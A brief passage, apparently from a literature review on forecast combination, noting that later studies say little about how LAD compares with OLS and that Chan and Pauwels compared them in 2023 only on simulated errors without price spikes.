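These later studies tell us little about how LAD compares with OLS, because they compare new methods with single models, the simple average or restricted least squares. Chan and Pauwels compared LAD and OLS directly in 2023, but on simulated errors without price spikes.
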